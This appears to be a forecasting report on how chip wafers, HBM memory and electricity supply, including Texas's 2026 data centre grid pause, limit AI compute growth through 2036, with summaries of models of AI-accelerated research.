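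Speculative projects make the queues longer. Developers can apply in several places for a data centre they will build only once, and some will never find a customer. According to the IET, a professional body for engineers, 140 proposed data centres in Britain could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. Forecasters will greatly overestimate demand if they add up such requests, and may overestimate the delay if they treat the longest wait as typical.

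Local opposition adds another risk. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that New York has a statewide moratorium on data centres. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD. Building far from cities would avoid some of this opposition, but developers rarely do. Of 21 large American AI sites now being built, only two are more than 65 km from the nearest city of 100,000 or more people, according to Kauf.

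### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centres until they had audited every project. Developers had to disclose their financing, ownership, power and water use, and plans to protect neighbours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), also postponed "Batch Zero", its first study of how much power it could supply to large new customers considered together.

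ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests to connect 474 GW of demand, about 90% of them from data centres. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) compares this with the state's record demand of 91 GW, set that July. Much of the requested demand will never materialise, as the chairman of the state's utility commission said in June (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*).

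Applying to connect a data center to the grid costs little compared with building one. Most large customers had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a one-gigawatt site, that is $50 million, or 0.1% of the roughly $50 billion needed to build it.

The order has two probable exemptions, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026):

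- Data centres in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, including those around El Paso.
- Data centres that run entirely on their own power and never connect to ERCOT's grid.

KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centres could face delays.

In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, so it also affected projects with their own generators. The state's environmental agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The audit of grid connections was still unfinished in early December. ERCOT planned to complete it by 10 December and present it on 17 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

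The delay may continue after the audit ends. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised her own moratorium when she takes office in January. The uncertainty matters more for a forecast than a pause of a few months, because developers have to order turbines and transformers years before they know whether they can connect to the grid.

### Ways around the grid queue

**On-site gas.** A developer can build a power plant next to the data centre. Developers of the largest campuses proposed in 2025 plan to do this without a grid connection, according to the Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Kauf counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects for American data centres, but the IEA reports that land clearing or construction has begun on only about a fifth of these projects.

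A site that relies on its own gas plant needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The IEA estimates that developers must build 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs, so a one-gigawatt site requires 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. The generators come from the same turbine makers that supply utilities, and the IEA doubts that on-site power is always faster than a grid connection. It expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030.

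The load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and batteries smooth these swings. The IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. Batteries can also supply a site during a short shortage or store solar power for the night, but they do not generate electricity. If solar panels average 20% of their rated output, a one-gigawatt site running on solar power alone needs at least 5 GW of panels, plus enough batteries to last through nights and cloudy days.

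**Flexible demand.** Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so the grids have spare capacity most of the time. Duke University researchers calculated that American grids could serve nearly 100 GW of new demand if large customers cut their yearly consumption by 0.5%, with the cuts made during those peak hours, according to Mother Jones (2025). Each cut would last less than three hours on average. The CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, notes that these customers could connect without new power plants or transmission upgrades.

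Such cuts cost little. A one-gigawatt site that costs $50 billion and lasts five years costs $10 billion a year, so losing 0.5% of its output wastes about $50 million. Leaving the finished site idle for a year for lack of a connection would waste the full $10 billion. Batteries or generators could also keep the chips running during the cuts.

However, the 100 GW is a national total, and spare capacity in one state does not help a data centre in a crowded cluster elsewhere. Grid operators also have to trust that customers will cut their use when asked. A 2025 Texas law partly addresses this by requiring large new customers to accept disconnection in an emergency.

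**Data centres in orbit.** Several companies have proposed data centres on satellites, where solar panels can work almost continuously and no grid operator has to approve a connection. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert 30% of it would need about 2.5 km² to supply one gigawatt. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, and even ideal radiators at 27 °C that emit from both sides would need another 1.1 km². Rockets would have to launch the panels and radiators as well as the chips.

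The five largest sites that Epoch AI expects companies to complete by 2028 are all on the ground, so forecasts should include orbital power only from the 2030s, as a possibility.

### Can money buy enough power?

CSIS argues that power is already the binding limit in the United States. It reports that the largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they own, and that developers care far more about getting power quickly than about its price. xAI, for example, rented mobile gas generators for its Memphis site instead of waiting for the grid.

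That example also supports the opposite view, because xAI got its power. Epoch AI argued in its newsletter in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Electricity is cheap compared with chips. At $60 per megawatt-hour, power for a one-gigawatt site running all year costs about $530 million. Tripling the price would add about $1.1 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what the site itself costs per year. A company can easily afford that increase if its chips would otherwise sit idle.

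The record so far favours Epoch AI's view. Data centres designed for AI more than tripled their capacity in 18 months, according to the IEA's satellite tracking. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less, although a study of sites that got power will underestimate the usual wait. Memory makers have sold much of their 2027 output in advance, which suggests buyers expect to be able to run the chips.

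But when one company outbids another for a turbine, the number of turbines stays the same. The industry as a whole can get around the limit by paying more only while it needs a small share of new supply. World electricity demand grew about 3% in 2025, or roughly 830 TWh, equivalent to 95 GW running all year. Data centres accounted for only 70 TWh of that increase.

If AI power keeps growing 1.8-fold a year from 30 GW, it has to rise by about 24 GW in 2026, 42 GW in 2027, 75 GW in 2028 and 134 GW in 2029. Even if the new sites used only 80% of their capacity on average, the 2029 increase alone would exceed global growth in electricity use in 2025. For the next two years or so, the industry can probably keep power shortages from stopping it by spending more, though it will face delays and have to use expensive generators. By about 2029, compute can keep growing 2.5-fold a year only if the world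 builds power plants much faster or chip efficiency improves much faster.

### The ceiling on energy captured on Earth

Forethought estimates how far AI's energy supply could grow if regulation, cost and construction time did not matter. It multiplies two factors:

1. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote in early 2025. That share could rise about 100-fold, to between 10 and 30%.
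2. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold.

Together they allow a 300,000-fold increase, or about five orders of magnitude, not counting any improvement in operations per joule. Capturing all the sun's output with panels in space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

AI's share has grown since then. The 169 TWh derived from the IEA's figures is about 0.6% of the world's electricity, so reaching 10 to 30% would now mean a 17- to 50-fold increase instead of a 100-fold one. The total increase would still be 50,000- to 150,000-fold, close to five orders of magnitude.

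The 3,000-fold increase is much more speculative. Increasing electricity generation alone by that much would mean generating about 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly 6% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Solar farms with panels that convert a fifth of the light would have to intercept more than a quarter of that sunlight. If AI's power use could keep growing 1.8-fold a year, it would rise by five orders of magnitude in about 20 years, but the limits on building power plants would slow it long before then.

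## Putting the limits together in one forecast

Whichever of chips, memory and electricity is scarcest limits total compute in any year. Combining the earlier estimates gives growth in installed compute of about 2.1-fold a year through 2029 without AI's help and 2.2- to 2.3-fold with it. From 2030 to 2036, growth is about 1.7-fold a year if AI speeds up only chip design, 1.9-fold if it also speeds up process research, and 2.2-fold if AI and robots also speed up construction. All these rates are below the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales since 2024.

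### Why the smallest limit counts

New compute in a year is the smallest of these three amounts:

- Processor wafers × performance per wafer
- HBM supply × performance per gigabyte of HBM
- New power × operations per joule

Gains that raise the same limit multiply. For example, twice as many wafers with twice the performance per wafer allow four times as much compute. When there are several limits, the lowest one sets the total. Suppose processors allow 10 units of new compute, power allows 6 and memory allows 4. The world gets 4 units. Doubling the supply of processors doesn't change that total, and doubling the supply of memory raises it only to 6, because power then becomes the lowest limit.

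Forecasters have to compare the limits for each year because the scarcest input changes. Someone who compared only the 2036 totals would identify power as the limit and miss several years in which memory had slowed growth.

Adding up the room for improvement shows how far AI could progress, but not how fast. Forethought estimates about 12 orders of magnitude of possible improvement from software, 6 from chip technology and 5 from chip production on Earth, for a total of 23.

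### The inputs

The forecast measures compute in units of the amount added in 2026. The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, for example from 1 to 3, so 2 was added that year. If 2026 adds 2.5 times as much, or 5, the stock reaches 8, which is 1.6 times the amount added in 2026.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI power at the end of 2026 | 54 GW, of which 24 GW is new | 30 GW a year earlier, growing 1.8-fold |
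| Processor wafers for AI | 1.85-fold a year to 2029 | More EUV machines and a rising share for AI |
| HBM supply in bits | 1.55-fold a year to 2029, then 1.3-fold | TrendForce's 2027 forecast, then more machines and denser memory |
| Performance per gigabyte of HBM | 1.25-fold a year | H100 to Rubin |
| Performance per wafer and per watt | 1.35-fold a year | Recent chip improvement |
| New power for AI | At most 80 GW a year | Judgement |
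| Effect of AI on research | Doubles the pace | Judgement |

TrendForce's forecast covers only 2027, but older estimates support similar growth for longer. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that SK Hynix expected HBM demand to grow 60% a year, while one analyst firm expected production to grow 45% a year until 2028.

The 80 GW limit also represents a limit on how much investors will spend. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 80 GW costs $4 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts current AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year. Investment by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the forecast allows for about one more quadrupling.

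### If AI speeds up only chip design

Design and manufacturing have contributed about equally to recent gains in performance per wafer, so each accounts for a factor of about 1.16 a year. If AI doubles the pace of design gains, the design factor rises to 1.16², or 1.35, which adds a factor of 1.16 a year. The extra gain starts in 2028 because most of a chip's output arrives about two years after tape-out.

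The forecast applies the same extra gain to performance per gigabyte and per watt. This assumption is optimistic for text generation, where a faster processor still has to wait for memory. The table shows how much new compute each input allows.

| New compute allowed by (2026 = 1) | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 2.5 | 7.3 | 21 |
| Memory | 1.9 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Power | 4.5 | 7.1 | 11 |
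| **Smallest** | **1.9** | **4.4** | **9.8** |

Memory limits growth in all three years. The stock of installed compute grows from 1.6 to 17.7 units, or 2.2-fold a year. Without AI's help in chip design it would reach 14.6 units, so that help adds about a fifth to the stock by the end of 2029. Prices already reflect the memory shortage, since memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

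Faster growth in memory supply would speed up compute growth only a little before power became the limit. If HBM supply grew 1.8-fold a year instead of 1.55-fold, compute would grow only 2.35-fold a year, because there wouldn't be enough power to run all the new chips in 2029.

Even at the original rate of HBM growth, power becomes the limit in 2030. AI data centres would have about 210 GW by the end of 2029, and adding 80 GW a year would bring them to 770 GW by 2036, an average growth of 1.2-fold a year. If owners replace old chips often enough, the average efficiency of installed chips can grow as fast as that of new chips.

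Design gains slow down because less improvement remains possible. By the earlier rough estimate, better design could make today's chips about seven times as efficient without better manufacturing. AI-assisted designers would have achieved a factor of 2.1 by the end of 2029. Spreading the remaining factor of 3.3 over seven years gives 1.19-fold a year, barely above the 1.16-fold expected without AI. Manufacturing adds 1.16-fold and power 1.2-fold, so compute grows 1.66-fold a year. Without AI it would grow 1.63-fold, which suggests that AI-driven design has mostly made gains arrive earlier.

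### If AI also speeds up process research

Process research makes little difference before 2030, because TSMC takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of technology and has already announced its main processes for 2028 and 2029. Yields can improve sooner. If AI helps factories find defects and produce 10% more working processors and memory stacks in 2029, compute grows about 2.3-fold a year over the three years instead of 2.2-fold.

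In the forecast, the pace of manufacturing gains doubles from 2030, rising from 1.16-fold to 1.35-fold a year. With design gains of 1.19-fold and power growth of 1.2-fold, compute grows 1.9-fold a year. The newest chips in 2036 would be about 90 times as efficient as the best chips of 2026. The estimated ceiling for 16-bit operations is about 130 times the 2026 level, so little room would remain for further gains.

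### If AI and robots also speed up construction

Machines, factories and power plants take too long to build for robots to matter much by 2029. The forecast assumes 5% more capacity in 2028 and 15% more in 2029, close to the earlier estimate for AI doing office work in the chip industry. Compute then grows a little over 2.3-fold a year.

In this case, the power capacity added each year grows 30% annually after 2029, and chip supply keeps up. ASML's plans for 2027 and 2028 imply similar growth in its output, and the case assumes that the wider economy can sustain that growth for seven years. AI power capacity would reach about 2,300 GW in 2036. If data centres used 80% of that capacity on average, they would need more than half as much electricity as the whole world uses today.

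| Case | Growth a year, 2027–2029 | Growth a year, 2030–2036 | Ten-year increase | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 2.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 270-fold | Memory, then power |
| Chip design only | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 380-fold | Memory, then power |
| Design and process research | 2.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 1,100-fold | Memory, then power |
| Design, process research and construction | 2.3-fold | 2.2-fold | 3,400-fold | Memory, then power; efficiency ceiling in about 2037 |

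If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would increase about 9,500-fold in ten years. In each of these cases, AI's help makes up for only part of the coming slowdown.

### Changing the two most uncertain inputs

The effect of AI on research and the amount of new power are the hardest inputs to estimate. The next table shows the effect of changing each one separately in the case where AI speeds up both design and process research.

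| Change | Growth a year, 2027–2029 | Growth a year, 2030–2036 | Ten-year increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 1,100-fold |
| AI does not speed up research | 2.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 270-fold |
| AI makes research four times as fast | 2.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 1,400-fold |
| At most 40 GW of new power a year | 2.0-fold | 1.8-fold | 560-fold |
| Up to 160 GW of new power a year | 2.3-fold | 2.1-fold | 1,900-fold |

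Doubling the pace of research roughly quadruples compute in 2036, but doubling it again adds only about a quarter more. With research four times as fast, chips would reach the estimated efficiency ceiling in about 2034, and compute could then grow only as fast as power. If the true ceiling were higher, very fast research would increase compute more.

More power has no effect on growth in the first three years because memory is scarcer. Less power slows growth from 2028. An investment slump would have the same effect, since companies would order fewer data centres even if utilities could power them.

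### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

Epoch AI did an earlier version of this exercise in 2024, asking whether the compute used for the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. For each of four limits, it estimated the likely supply in 2030 and the largest run that supply would allow.

| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW, spread over several American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
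| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside and between chips | Not a supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit exists because many training steps must happen one after another, and each has to wait for calculations and messages to finish.

The power estimate started with 40 GW of capacity in all American data centres. Growth of 15% a year would raise it to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one run.

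A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 27 MW. Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, shorter number formats to save another factor of two, and runs to last three times as long, so power would rise only about 200-fold, to about 6 GW.

Epoch AI combined the limits and reached a central estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and enough for fourfold annual growth to continue until 2030. Chips alone would have allowed 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the median case. The combined figure is lower because any one of several uncertain limits could restrict the size of a training run. If two independent limits each have a 50% chance of allowing a given run, the chance that both allow it is 25%. Epoch AI also treated some of the inputs as correlated, since a company that invests heavily in chips will probably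 invest in power too.

AI power capacity has grown much faster than Epoch AI expected. Its central forecast was that American capacity would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. By then, the world had about 30 GW of AI capacity. If the United States had half of that, the share Epoch AI later assumed in its projections, it had about 15 GW.

The chip forecast was more accurate. Epoch AI expected the number of processor dies to grow 30 to 100% a year and performance per chip 44%, which together mean 1.9- to 2.9-fold annual growth in compute. Compute has actually grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is within that range. But Epoch AI expected output of the most advanced wafers to grow only 5 to 20% a year, and later estimated that it grew 53% in 2025. Epoch AI was right to treat HBM as a major constraint.

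The central result is still untested. The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take a 400-fold increase. In the design-only case above, the world's compute grows about 18-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. The remaining factor of 22 would have to come from giving one run a larger share of the world's chips, running it for longer or using the chips more efficiently. The gap is smaller if companies have already done larger runs without disclosing them.

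OpenAI and Anthropic have so far expanded their compute faster than the world total by taking larger shares of it. Epoch AI points out that this can't continue once they have most of the world's compute. Their growth would then depend on total production.

### What makes other forecasts fast or slow

Forethought's scenarios differ mainly in how much AI can improve its own software before hardware becomes the limit. Forethought measures progress in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency.

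In Forethought's gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology improves fast enough to sustain acceleration, so progress speeds up only as AI and robots build more factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because fabs take time to build. It then accelerates until effective compute doubles within months, because the scenario assumes robots can keep building more robots and factories for a long time before physical limits stop them.

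The bumpy scenario begins with a burst of software progress that slows after about three orders of magnitude. Hardware progress then starts slowly and accelerates later. It lags because the easy software improvements are used up before they have made factories much quicker to build. In a third, rapid scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude and shortens factory construction times before its progress slows.

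The construction case above resembles the start of the gradual scenario, but it leaves out the later acceleration because it fixes the growth of new power at 30% a year. Growth would accelerate only if that rate rose as robots multiplied. Forethought's argument supports this possibility but doesn't include a yearly rate to use in a forecast.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the gap between what AI software could do and what the available hardware can run. In the paper's example, ASI (AI far more capable than AGI) needs 100 times as much compute as AGI (AI with broad human-level ability), while available compute grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year, or 28% compounded annually.

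Let F be the available compute divided by the compute AGI needs, at the moment the software is ready for AGI. The time from then until there is enough compute for ASI is:

Years = ln(100/F) / 0.25

In the scenario Burtsev uses for this example, software alone would take 11.8 years to get from AGI to ASI.

| F | Years until there is enough compute for ASI | Effect of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.1 | No delay |
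| 2 | 15.6 | ASI about 4 years later |
| 0.75 | 19.6 | AGI about 1 year later, ASI about 8 |

This example is slow because compute has a low growth rate. If compute grew 1.66-fold a year, the later rate in the design-only case, it would grow 50-fold in 7.7 years, and hardware would cause no delay at F = 2. Burtsev says his values illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates.

His model also shows why a long delay slows a feedback loop. Suppose each improvement leads to another twice as large, one development cycle later. The effect can then grow at most fourfold a year with a six-month cycle, but at most 1.4-fold a year if the cycle is the roughly 25 months from a chip's tape-out to most of its output. Adding researchers can't raise that rate unless it also shortens the cycle.

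In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion without numerically modeling the factories. They argue that work requiring physical manipulation, such as making better AI chips, can't be sped up without limit and will therefore dampen self-improvement. Software research can also be slow if each new experiment must be larger than the last.

Their growth figures point to faster progress. They multiply three annual trends: 1.5-fold more compute per dollar, 2.5-fold more investment and 3-fold better algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. Multiplying is correct because effective compute is the product of all three.

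However, the result depends on investment continuing to grow 2.5-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion, it would pass $60 trillion within five years, about the annual earnings of all the world's workers according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. Genewein and colleagues recognise that investment may slow, but even without that growth they expect the cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year.

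### Could better software make up for slower hardware?

The strongest reason to think these hardware limits matter less is that better algorithms let developers get more from the chips they have. In the design-only case, compute grows 1.66-fold a year after 2029. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute then grows fivefold a year, compared with 7.5-fold at today's rates of 2.5-fold for compute and threefold for algorithms. If AI doubled the pace of software progress, algorithms would improve ninefold a year and effective compute would grow 15-fold, so software could more than offset the hardware slowdown.

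Software can also improve without new factories. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that there is a 50% chance that software progress could accelerate by itself. In Burtsev's model, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each level of ability, which has the same effect as adding hardware.

But software researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict on how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

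If progress depends on full-scale experiments, compute still limits it even with better algorithms, because they don't increase the number of these experiments that researchers can run. Whitfill and Wu define that number as research compute divided by the compute used to train the largest models. An algorithm that doubles training efficiency does so for both the experiments and the largest models, so the ratio stays the same.

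Smaller experiments could ease this limit. If a test at a thousandth of full scale predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this fixed advantage doesn't remove the limit, because researchers eventually use up the extra tests. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. The less they can improve, the more closely software progress will follow the supply of new chips, memory and power.
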